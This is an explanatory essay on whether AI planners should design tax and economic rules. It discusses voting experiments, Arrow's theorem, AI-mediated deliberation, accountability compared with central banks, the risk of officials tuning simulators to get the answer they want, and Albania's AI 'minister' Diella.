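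The planner trained on "rational" players offers some further reassurance, because it neglected the rich player, who then stopped giving, and it lost the vote. However, the rich player was protected only by having so much to withhold. With allowances of 10, 2, 2 and 2, the rich player holds 10 of the 16 coins. If the allowances were 10, 9, 8 and 3, the poorest player would hold only 3 of the 30 coins, and the others could neglect that player and lose little.

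Koster and colleagues had data from about 300 pilot games with those allowances. But they trained and tested the final rule only in games where one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts. The experiments therefore don't show how a vote-seeking planner would treat a poor minority.

The three-worker economy suggests that majority voting can leave a minority badly off. If the skills are 1, 3 and 3, both skilled workers vote for no tax, which leaves the unskilled worker with a utility of 0.50. A tax of 46% would raise this to 1.72. Many minorities are not defined by income. For example, a majority of healthy workers could vote against support for people who are too ill to work.

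Adding protections could prevent such outcomes, but someone would have to decide how strong to make them. In the original three-worker economy, suppose the majority chooses the tax but must respect a minimum for the skilled worker:

- If the skilled worker may not lose anything compared with no tax, the tax is 0%.
- If that worker must keep at least 60% of the utility they would have with no tax, it is about 36%.
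- If there is no minimum, it is 42%.

Whoever writes the protection therefore chooses much of the objective, and voting was supposed to take that choice away from researchers.

### Whose votes count?

Koster and colleagues recruited their voters from UK and US users of the websites Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. An economic rule also affects children, people who never do paid tasks online, and sometimes people in other countries.

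Leaving people out of a study can reverse its result. Suppose 70% of a population would join, and 60% of them support a rule, while only 25% of everyone else does. The study's result would be 60% support, but support in the whole population would be 49.5%, just short of a majority.

The researchers also decided how many rich and poor players to put in each group. Poorer players had three of the four votes, so the design of the game partly determined which rules could win.

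Tacchetti and colleagues say that researchers who train a planner on people's preferences must decide whom to sample and how to combine their views. They suggest choosing the people most affected, or using machine learning to help select representatives without bias. Another option is to set quotas. For *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) recruited people through Prolific to match the US population in age, gender, race and political affiliation. Quotas correct imbalances in the traits they cover, but the sample still leaves out people who don't take part in online studies.

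### Voting on the goal instead of the rule

The players in Democratic AI voted on rules they had experienced, which would be hard to arrange for a tax system. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making*, propose a vote on the planner's objective instead. Each round has four steps:

1. People report their preferences about objectives, such as total utility, the product of everyone's utilities, or the utility of the worst-off person.
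2. A voting method turns these reports into one objective.
3. The planner looks for the rule that best achieves it. The designers can limit how far the new rule may differ from the old one.
4. People live under the rule for a while. The next vote then starts from the economy as they left it.

With this division of labour, voters don't have to judge a seven-bracket tax schedule, and they can change the objective if they dislike the results. Zhang and colleagues don't require majority rule, so a different voting method could give minorities more weight. But voters may struggle to predict an objective's effects. Few people would guess that an objective of income multiplied by equality leads to a 31% tax in the three-worker economy.

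The voting method can also include the planner's own preferences. Zhang and colleagues say these preferences could express a moral standard or another bias, or the aims of an auctioneer who only wants revenue. A government using the system would need to publish how much weight the planner's preferences had, since a large weight could make the public's votes irrelevant.

Their example is a game in which agents pick apples and a planner taxes them. The planner maximises

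η × total apples + (1 − η) × apples of the worst-off agent,

where η is the agents' average selfishness, from 0 to 1. Nobody actually votes, because the formula assumes that selfish agents want the highest total. This assumption fails for poor agents. If the three workers were all completely selfish, η would be 1 and the planner would maximise the total, which means no tax. Two of the three would have voted for 42%.

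Zhang and colleagues report no experimental results, and they leave two important problems open: how to respect minority views, and how to stop people from misreporting their preferences. They also allow AI systems to be voters. Simulated voters, like those in the elections that Karten and colleagues ran, can help test a voting method, but their values come from researchers or a language model.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

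Any vote on objectives runs into a result that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s. Suppose a voting method turns people's rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group, whatever the individual rankings are. Arrow proved that no such method can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
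- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

For example, nine people vote on three objectives, which would lead to taxes of 0%, 31% and 42%. Four prefer the first, three the second and two the third. If the objective with the most first choices wins, the tax is 0%, although the other five voters would all rather have 31%. If the ballot had left out the 42% option, 31% would have won by five votes to four. Another voting method could avoid this problem, but it would break one of the conditions in some other case.

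Voting can still be useful, but the theorem implies that the result can depend on the voting method and the list of options, so whoever chooses these has some power over the planner. The theorem doesn't apply to a vote between only two options, as in Democratic AI, but somebody still has to choose the two. Koster and colleagues present their own choice of rival rules as one way humans kept control.

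A vote on a single tax rate can also avoid the problem. If each person has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative. This is why the three workers reach a clear decision.

Votes on how to divide money are less orderly because they can cycle endlessly. Suppose three people vote on how to share 6 coins. A split of 3, 3 and 0 loses to one of 4, 0 and 2, because the first and third people gain. That split loses to 0, 2 and 4, which in turn loses to 3, 3 and 0. A tax schedule with seven rates can create the same problem. Koster and colleagues found no such cycles when simulated players compared mixtures of the three philosophical rules, but those mixtures are a small part of the possible ways to share a fund.

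Asking people how strongly they feel would avoid Arrow's theorem, which applies only to rankings. But it would reward exaggeration, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They also doubt that one person's strength of feeling can be compared directly with another's.

### Adding discussion to the vote

Tacchetti and colleagues say that training on votes captures only a limited version of democracy, because it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. The voters in Democratic AI chose between two referees and could not explain their objections or suggest a third option.

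Discussion can change the objective itself. Tessler and colleagues give the example of the US system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, it considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant was likely to add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older patients and whether it ignored medical urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors. A vote between the two original factors could not have produced this formula, but the process took 20 years.

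AI might make this faster. Tessler and colleagues discuss the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system for finding common ground in groups of up to five people. Each person writes an opinion, and a language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice election uses these predicted rankings to pick the winner. People then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided.

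But the system still needs a rule for combining people's views. An earlier version tried both a utilitarian score and a score that counted only the most dissatisfied person, so someone has to choose a social welfare function. In the later version, minority opinions had roughly proportional influence on the first statement and more than proportional influence after the critiques. The system has not been tested on larger groups, but Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into tables of ten and then combining the tables' statements in stages.

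*Generative Social Choice* (2025) takes a different approach to minorities. It looks for a set of statements that represents the range of opinions proportionally, rather than one statement for everyone. It relates the problem to participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget. Its method also searches for new options instead of relying on a fixed list, which reduces the power of whoever sets the options. This approach fits decisions where a government can adopt several statements or fund several projects, but a government usually has to settle on one income tax.

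Discussion also takes time, even with an AI mediator. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and offers a platform where AI agents deliberate for them. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, want AI to make it easier for people to take part without replacing their judgement.

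Anthis and colleagues tested how people feel about such agents. In their experiment, 746 people helped to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety, using three methods in random order. They rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10:

| Method | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Joining a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Sending an AI agent to speak for them | 6.9 |
| Giving their views to a single AI, which decided | 6.1 |

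Anthis and colleagues report that sending an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly. That figure comes from a questionnaire after each method. When people compared the three methods side by side, sending an agent closed about 58% of the gap.

The researchers first asked agents representing simulated people to write general policy statements, and the agents agreed as soon as they could. The researchers then switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another. Taxes involve the same kind of conflict, so a planner would learn very little from agreement on a vague goal such as "a fair tax system".

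In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, agents instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures had more influence. So did agents that spoke later and agents based on Claude Opus 5. If people used agents like these to choose a tax planner's objective, those with a better model or cleverer instructions would have more say than others, which an ordinary vote is meant to prevent.

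None of these systems passed its result to a planner that designed a tax. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to dealing with economic rules. It reports an experiment with 181 people on proposals about hiring and the minimum wage, including one to raise the US federal minimum to $30 an hour. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of work, and an interactive chart let participants hear one another's recordings. Everyone then saw decisions that went against their preferences. People who had used the chart rated the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more, but they were not consistently more willing to talk to those who disagreed with them.

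The recordings changed how people felt about the decisions, but not the decisions. The same tool could therefore make people more willing to accept a bad rule. To improve the rule, designers would have to hear about people's experiences before choosing the planner's objective.

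## Would AI-designed economic rules be legitimate, and who would answer for them?

In political philosophy, a government is legitimate if it has a right to make rules that people have reason to accept, even if they lose by them. Someone who voted against a tax rise usually still owes the tax, because parliament had the right to pass it. People can feel that a decision is legitimate without having good reason to accept it. Accountability is narrower. It means that someone must explain a rule, and that people can challenge it and remove whoever is responsible for it.

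Philosophers disagree about where the right to make rules comes from. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher contrasts pure instrumentalists, who judge a way of making decisions only by its results, with pure proceduralists, who judge it by features such as whether the people affected can understand it and take part. Danaher thinks each view alone leads to odd conclusions. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedure mattered, a respectful process would be legitimate even if it clearly led to disaster. Danaher therefore considers both procedure and results, but nearly all the evidence on AI planners concerns results.

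### Three jobs for an AI planner

How much an AI planner needs to justify depends on its job:

1. The AI proposes a tax schedule, and a legislature debates, amends and votes on it.
2. The AI adjusts rates within limits set by law. For example, it might move a tax rate between 18% and 22%, by no more than one point a year.
3. The AI decides, and its schedule takes effect without a vote.

Proposing policy looks like the safest job for AI, because a legislature that passes an AI-proposed tax answers for it just as it would if economists had proposed it. Koster and colleagues want Democratic AI to stay in this role. They say their results don't support "AI government", and they want elected representatives to remain responsible for putting policies into effect.

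Danaher gives a reason to doubt that a human vote is always enough. In one version of an automated tax authority, a program selects people to audit only when an official asks it to. In another, it constantly searches the records and issues recommendations or court summonses, which officials can decline to carry out. In either version, officials who can't understand the program's reasons are poorly placed to overrule it. A legislature could have the same problem if it approved each new tax schedule only because the previous ones had worked. The AI would then in effect be deciding without anyone having voted to let it.

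### The case for judging by results

*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) uses the AI Economist as a leading example. Its defence has three premises: politics should first settle a society's fundamental values, the society should then adopt the policies that best serve those values, and AI is better than people at finding such policies in some areas. If all three are true, AI should choose the policies in those areas.

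Sætra asks readers to imagine a "magical decision box" that receives goals and constraints and returns policies. In rigorous tests, the box does much better than human experts and no major error has been found, but nobody can work out how it reaches its answers. Sætra argues that a society should use it.

The best argument for this view is that a flawed procedure also harms people. In the two-worker economy, the best flat tax nearly triples the poorer worker's utility. If a legislature can't agree on any tax, that worker misses out on this gain. Danaher accepts that the benefits can be large. Tax agencies often lack staff, and programs that find evaders can bring in money for public services. Danaher also discusses an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases, though programs can copy those biases.

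Sætra replies to several objections:

- **People would lose their say in politics.** Few people take part in making policy now, and a politics limited to basic values might be easier to join.
- **Nobody could understand the decisions.** Politicians don't follow all of their economists' calculations either, and can judge a proposal by its effects.
- **Nobody would be responsible.** A human council could supervise the AI, or the law could hold its makers liable.

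The defence also requires that people choose the goals democratically, that someone monitor the system for bias and other side effects, and that humans be able to take over if it fails.

The plan to leave values to people and methods to AI is hard to carry out for taxes. A goal such as "more income and more equality" doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other, or whether to tax wages or inheritances, and voters are divided on both questions. Sætra acknowledges that technical decisions are political too, but still wants to delegate them to AI.

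The argument also depends on the box's record, which the thought experiment assumes. Sætra says readers can disregard the paper until AI reaches the necessary level, but even a more capable AI would lack such a record until people had seen how its rules worked in a real economy. AI tax planners have so far produced results only in simulations and small games, so the argument from results doesn't yet justify letting one decide.

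Sætra has since sounded more cautious. According to a University of Oslo page, Sætra thinks people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger arguments for it, and should resist careless talk of "democratic" AI. In the Pondering AI interview *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, Sætra said that societies always combine technocracy with democracy but should be wary of going "all out" on technocracy.

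### The case against rules nobody can follow

Danaher's main argument is that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making, even if the decisions improve. He argues that a legitimate process must let people take part in it and understand it, and that this reliance reduces their opportunities to do either.

One of Danaher's examples is an Amazon warehouse where a program stores each item wherever there is space, so unrelated products sit side by side. This saves time and reduces waste. The workers know the purpose of the system, but they can't find anything without the program. Danaher fears that government could gradually become like this, with each step looking like an improvement.

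Danaher says people must be able to examine the factors behind a system's decisions, though not every detail, and not just know what the system is for. This is difficult because companies and governments often keep their programs secret. Machine-learning systems also develop their own rules, which even their programmers may not be able to explain. And programs build on other programs, so no one person understands the whole.

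This worry applies only partly to the AI Economist. Its tax schedule is a list of seven rates, and any taxpayer could use it to calculate a bill, but people lack an explanation of why the rates are what they are. A planner that changed its rates in response to thousands of pieces of economic data would be much more like the warehouse.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) challenges Danaher's explanation of the problem. On the paper's account, opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations. Algorithms don't seem to have those obligations in the way human rulers do, so critics need a different argument against rule by algorithm. But this objection matters mainly when an AI decides alone, because a finance minister who adopts an AI's tax schedule still has all the usual obligations to the public.

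Danaher doesn't recommend banning such systems, because that would mean giving up their benefits. He considers ways to keep people involved, such as human review, but doubts that any of them would solve the problem without sacrificing other things people value.

### Who deserves an explanation?

Lazar (2022) proposes a different test in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, which asks what people use power for, how they use it, and who holds it. Good results answer only the first question. To answer the second, a government must limit its power, follow clear rules that people know in advance, and allow people to challenge its decisions and replace those in charge. The third requires democratic authorisation, so competence doesn't give anyone a right to rule.

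Lazar argues that people must also be able to check the answers. In Lazar's example, a town uses a computer to choose 100 special litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen, and keeps no record. A stranger claiming to be a constable then orders you to pick up some litter. The town meant to give the constables authority, but none of them can prove it, so you have no reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to authorise them.

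On this view, the government owes explanations mainly to the whole community, not just to the person a decision affects. For example, someone who gains from an unlawful tax exemption may have no complaint, but everyone else does. The explanation must let a reasonably competent citizen tell whether the government is using its power properly. It doesn't have to cover every technical detail, and a general account of how the system works may be enough.

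*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises what Lazar expects such an explanation to show. The AI Economist, if a government used it today, would do well on only one of the four points:

| What an explanation must show | The AI Economist |
|---|---|
| The rules for its decisions | Clear, if the government publishes the seven tax rates |
| That its training data are suitable evidence | Weak, because it learned from simulated workers in an invented economy |
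| That its process is robust | Mixed, because repeated runs gave similar rates but changing the map altered them greatly |
| That it makes the right decisions for the right reasons | Missing, because its developers can't explain the rates intuitively |

### Would it be like an independent central bank?

Many democracies already let unelected experts at central banks set interest rates. Sætra compares an AI technocracy to the broader practice of handing technical questions to independent agencies.

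The Bank of England shows what accountability can look like. The elected government sets its inflation target of 2%. A committee of nine people votes on the interest rate and publishes the votes and minutes. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. Members of Parliament also question the bank's officials in public. Committee members serve fixed terms, and the law allows earlier dismissal only on narrow grounds, such as being unfit for the job. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can direct interest-rate policy.

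An AI that adjusted a rate within legal limits could have some of these features:

| Feature | Central bank | AI adjusting a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The elected government or the law sets the aim | The law could do the same |
| Reasons | Officials explain their votes and answer questions | Developers can publish tests, and a language model can write reasons, but these may not be the real causes of its choice |
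| Removal | The government can replace officials, usually when their terms end | The government can switch the system off at any time |
| Personal responsibility | Officials can lose their jobs and reputations | None, unless the law makes a named person responsible |

A mandate is the easiest feature to copy. An AI is easier to remove than a governor, but removing it achieves less. Officials have a reason to be careful because they could lose their jobs, whereas switching off a program punishes nobody and may leave the same people free to install another. A law could address this by requiring a minister or agency head to approve every change and answer for it in parliament.

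The reasons for delegating also differ. An independent central bank helps to remove the temptation a government may feel to accept higher inflation for a brief rise in output before an election. Taxes create a similar temptation, since a government can promise companies low taxes and then raise them once the companies have built their factories. This supports some limits on politicians' control of taxes, but not necessarily the use of an AI to set them.

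Most people also want low, stable inflation, while the main dispute about taxes is who should pay. This is a difference of degree, because interest rates also move money between savers and borrowers. The comparison therefore works best where a legislature can state a clear target. For example, it could limit pollution and let an AI adjust a charge until emissions meet the limit. The comparison is much weaker for an AI that decides how much the rich should pay.

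### What does a simple rule cost?

Zheng and colleagues think there is a trade-off between a tax's simplicity and social welfare. The tax schedules their AI designed combine rising and falling rates, which may be harder to explain than a schedule that only rises.

The two-worker economy shows how large this trade-off can be. Compare the best flat tax for the poorer worker with a tax of 80% on the first 5 units of income and nothing above that:

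| Tax | Total income | Poorer worker's utility | Richer worker's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% on all income | 5.6 | 1.39 | 2.62 |
| 80% on the first 5 units, 0% above | 9.2 | 2.10 | 2.58 |

Under the second tax, the richer worker keeps everything earned above 5 units, so they work as much as they would with no tax and earn 9. The tax on the first 5 units is 4, and half of this goes to the poorer worker. Choosing the flat tax for its simplicity would leave the poorer worker with 0.71 units less than the second tax would, a loss of about a third.

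The better tax can be stated in one sentence, but its rates alone don't show why it helps the poorer worker. An opponent could truthfully say that it takes 80% of everything the poorer worker earns and nothing from the richer worker's last units of income. To see the benefit, voters would have to accept a prediction about how the richer worker responds, and if that prediction were wrong, the tax might do harm. A public explanation therefore has to include the evidence about people's behaviour as well as the rates.

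Koster and colleagues kept Democratic AI's rule simple enough to chart by giving the planner no memory. This probably didn't hurt the rule much, because memory made little difference in the common-pool game. But the chart leaves out information that some players need. It uses the average fraction that the three poorer players give, and doesn't show how they divide their part of the fund. If two of them give everything and the third gives nothing, the chart shows the same result as if each had given two-thirds, although the third player would care very much about the difference.

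Tacchetti and colleagues say that transparency makes policies more legitimate, and that the conflict between making a system powerful and making it understandable may be fundamental. In the games, researchers twice replaced a neural network with a short rule that did about as well. Doing the same for real policies might partly resolve this conflict, because a legislature could debate the short rule and ignore the network that inspired it.

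### Who controls the simulator?

Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could use a future version of the AI Economist to increase inequality and hide this behind the AI's results. This wouldn't require changing the stated goal. Suppose a minister in the two-worker economy promises to help the poorer worker as much as possible but privately wants low taxes. If the true elasticity is 1, the best flat tax is 44%. By setting the elasticity to 3 in the simulator, the minister can get a recommendation of 21%, even though the AI correctly optimizes for the promised goal.

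The people who build the system could have similar power. Sætra notes that putting an AI in charge also gives power to the companies behind it, many of which want to maximise profits. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, a program that helps US courts decide whom to detain before trial. The head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

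Before releasing the pandemic version of the AI Economist, Salesforce hired the organisation Business for Social Responsibility to assess its risks to human rights. According to Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, the assessors warned that a simulation's "veneer of precision and objectivity" could lead people to trust it too much. Officials could also adjust the simulation until it supported the policy they already wanted. Because the data did not separate people by race, gender or age, the model could also miss harm to particular groups.

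Salesforce responded by requiring anyone who wanted the pandemic code to give their name, employer and intended use, and to agree to a code of conduct. The public demonstration had no controls that would let visitors search for a policy they liked. The company also published a "simulation card" describing the model's data, assumptions and limits.

For the tax version, Zheng and colleagues promised to publish the simulation code and asked two outside experts to review the ethical risks. Neither raised further concerns. Open code makes it easier for critics to find errors, but also for others to misuse the system. If a government used the system to set taxes, openness would matter more, because the officials most able to misuse it would already have the code.

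Open code wouldn't reveal how many simulations a minister had run before publishing the most convenient one. A government could address this by announcing the goal, the assumptions and the test for success before training starts. It could then pay outside researchers to repeat the work with their own assumptions. Legislators would then know before voting if a small change to an assumed elasticity reversed the recommendation.

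A trial period would limit the damage from a bad rule. For example, an old tax could return automatically after five years unless the legislature renewed its replacement. But people may respond differently to a tax they expect to end, so a successful trial wouldn't guarantee that a permanent tax would work. Keeping the old rules ready would also provide the kind of backup that Sætra asks for. Sætra points out that the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted many machine-learning systems trained on normal behaviour.

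A right of appeal protects against mistakes in individual cases. Lazar says that people who face an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and defend themselves. This helps a taxpayer whose income the authority has recorded wrongly, but not one whose bill is correct under a tax rate that is unfair to everyone in the same position. That taxpayer needs a legislature that can change the rate.

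### Do people accept economic decisions made by AI?

The votes for Democratic AI show that players liked how it shared the money, but they are weak evidence that people would accept an AI in charge, because the players did not know that one of the referees was an AI. Tacchetti and colleagues note that people may respond quite differently to an automated system than to one designed by humans.

Participants in Anthis and colleagues' budget experiment knew that AI was involved. On average, they rated their satisfaction with a single AI's decisions above the middle of the scale, but they were more satisfied when they joined the discussion themselves. This suggests that people will tolerate an AI's decision but prefer to take part. However, the decisions concerned a budget for AI safety rather than the participants' own taxes, and the experiment did not test how satisfied they would be if one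 human decided alone.

Involving people in the design may also make the rules more legitimate. Sætra describes WeBuildAI, a project in which the people involved in a food donation service helped design the algorithm that allocated the food. The service became more efficient, and people considered the results fairer. Involving everyone affected is much harder for a national tax.

A better test would show people the same tax but vary what they are told about who made it. Some would hear that an AI designed it, some that economists did, and some that an AI proposed it and a legislature approved it. This would separate people's opinion of the tax from their opinion of who made it.

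### Albania's AI "minister"

In the best-known government experiment, Albania gave the title of minister in September 2025 to Diella, an AI system intended to fight corruption in public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services. Even if it worked fully, Diella would choose winning bids by applying rules to individual companies and would not design the rules.

More than a year later, Diella's practical role in procurement seems smaller than its title suggests. In an undated notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the government said it aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. According to an October headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), Economy Minister Delina Ibrahimaj said its use would begin that autumn.

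By mid-November 2026, Diella had presented a new centralised purchasing system in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Prime Minister Edi Rama also announced that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would join Diella. Presenting a reform and assisting with purchases are very different from having the final say over a contract.

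In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. Giving an AI system the title of minister doesn't settle this. A company that loses a contract unfairly needs an official who can explain the decision and a court that can overturn it, and voters need someone they can remove from office.

The people behind the system need oversight too. On Diella's first anniversary, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a story from the Spanish news service EFE, reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for allegedly rigging public tenders.
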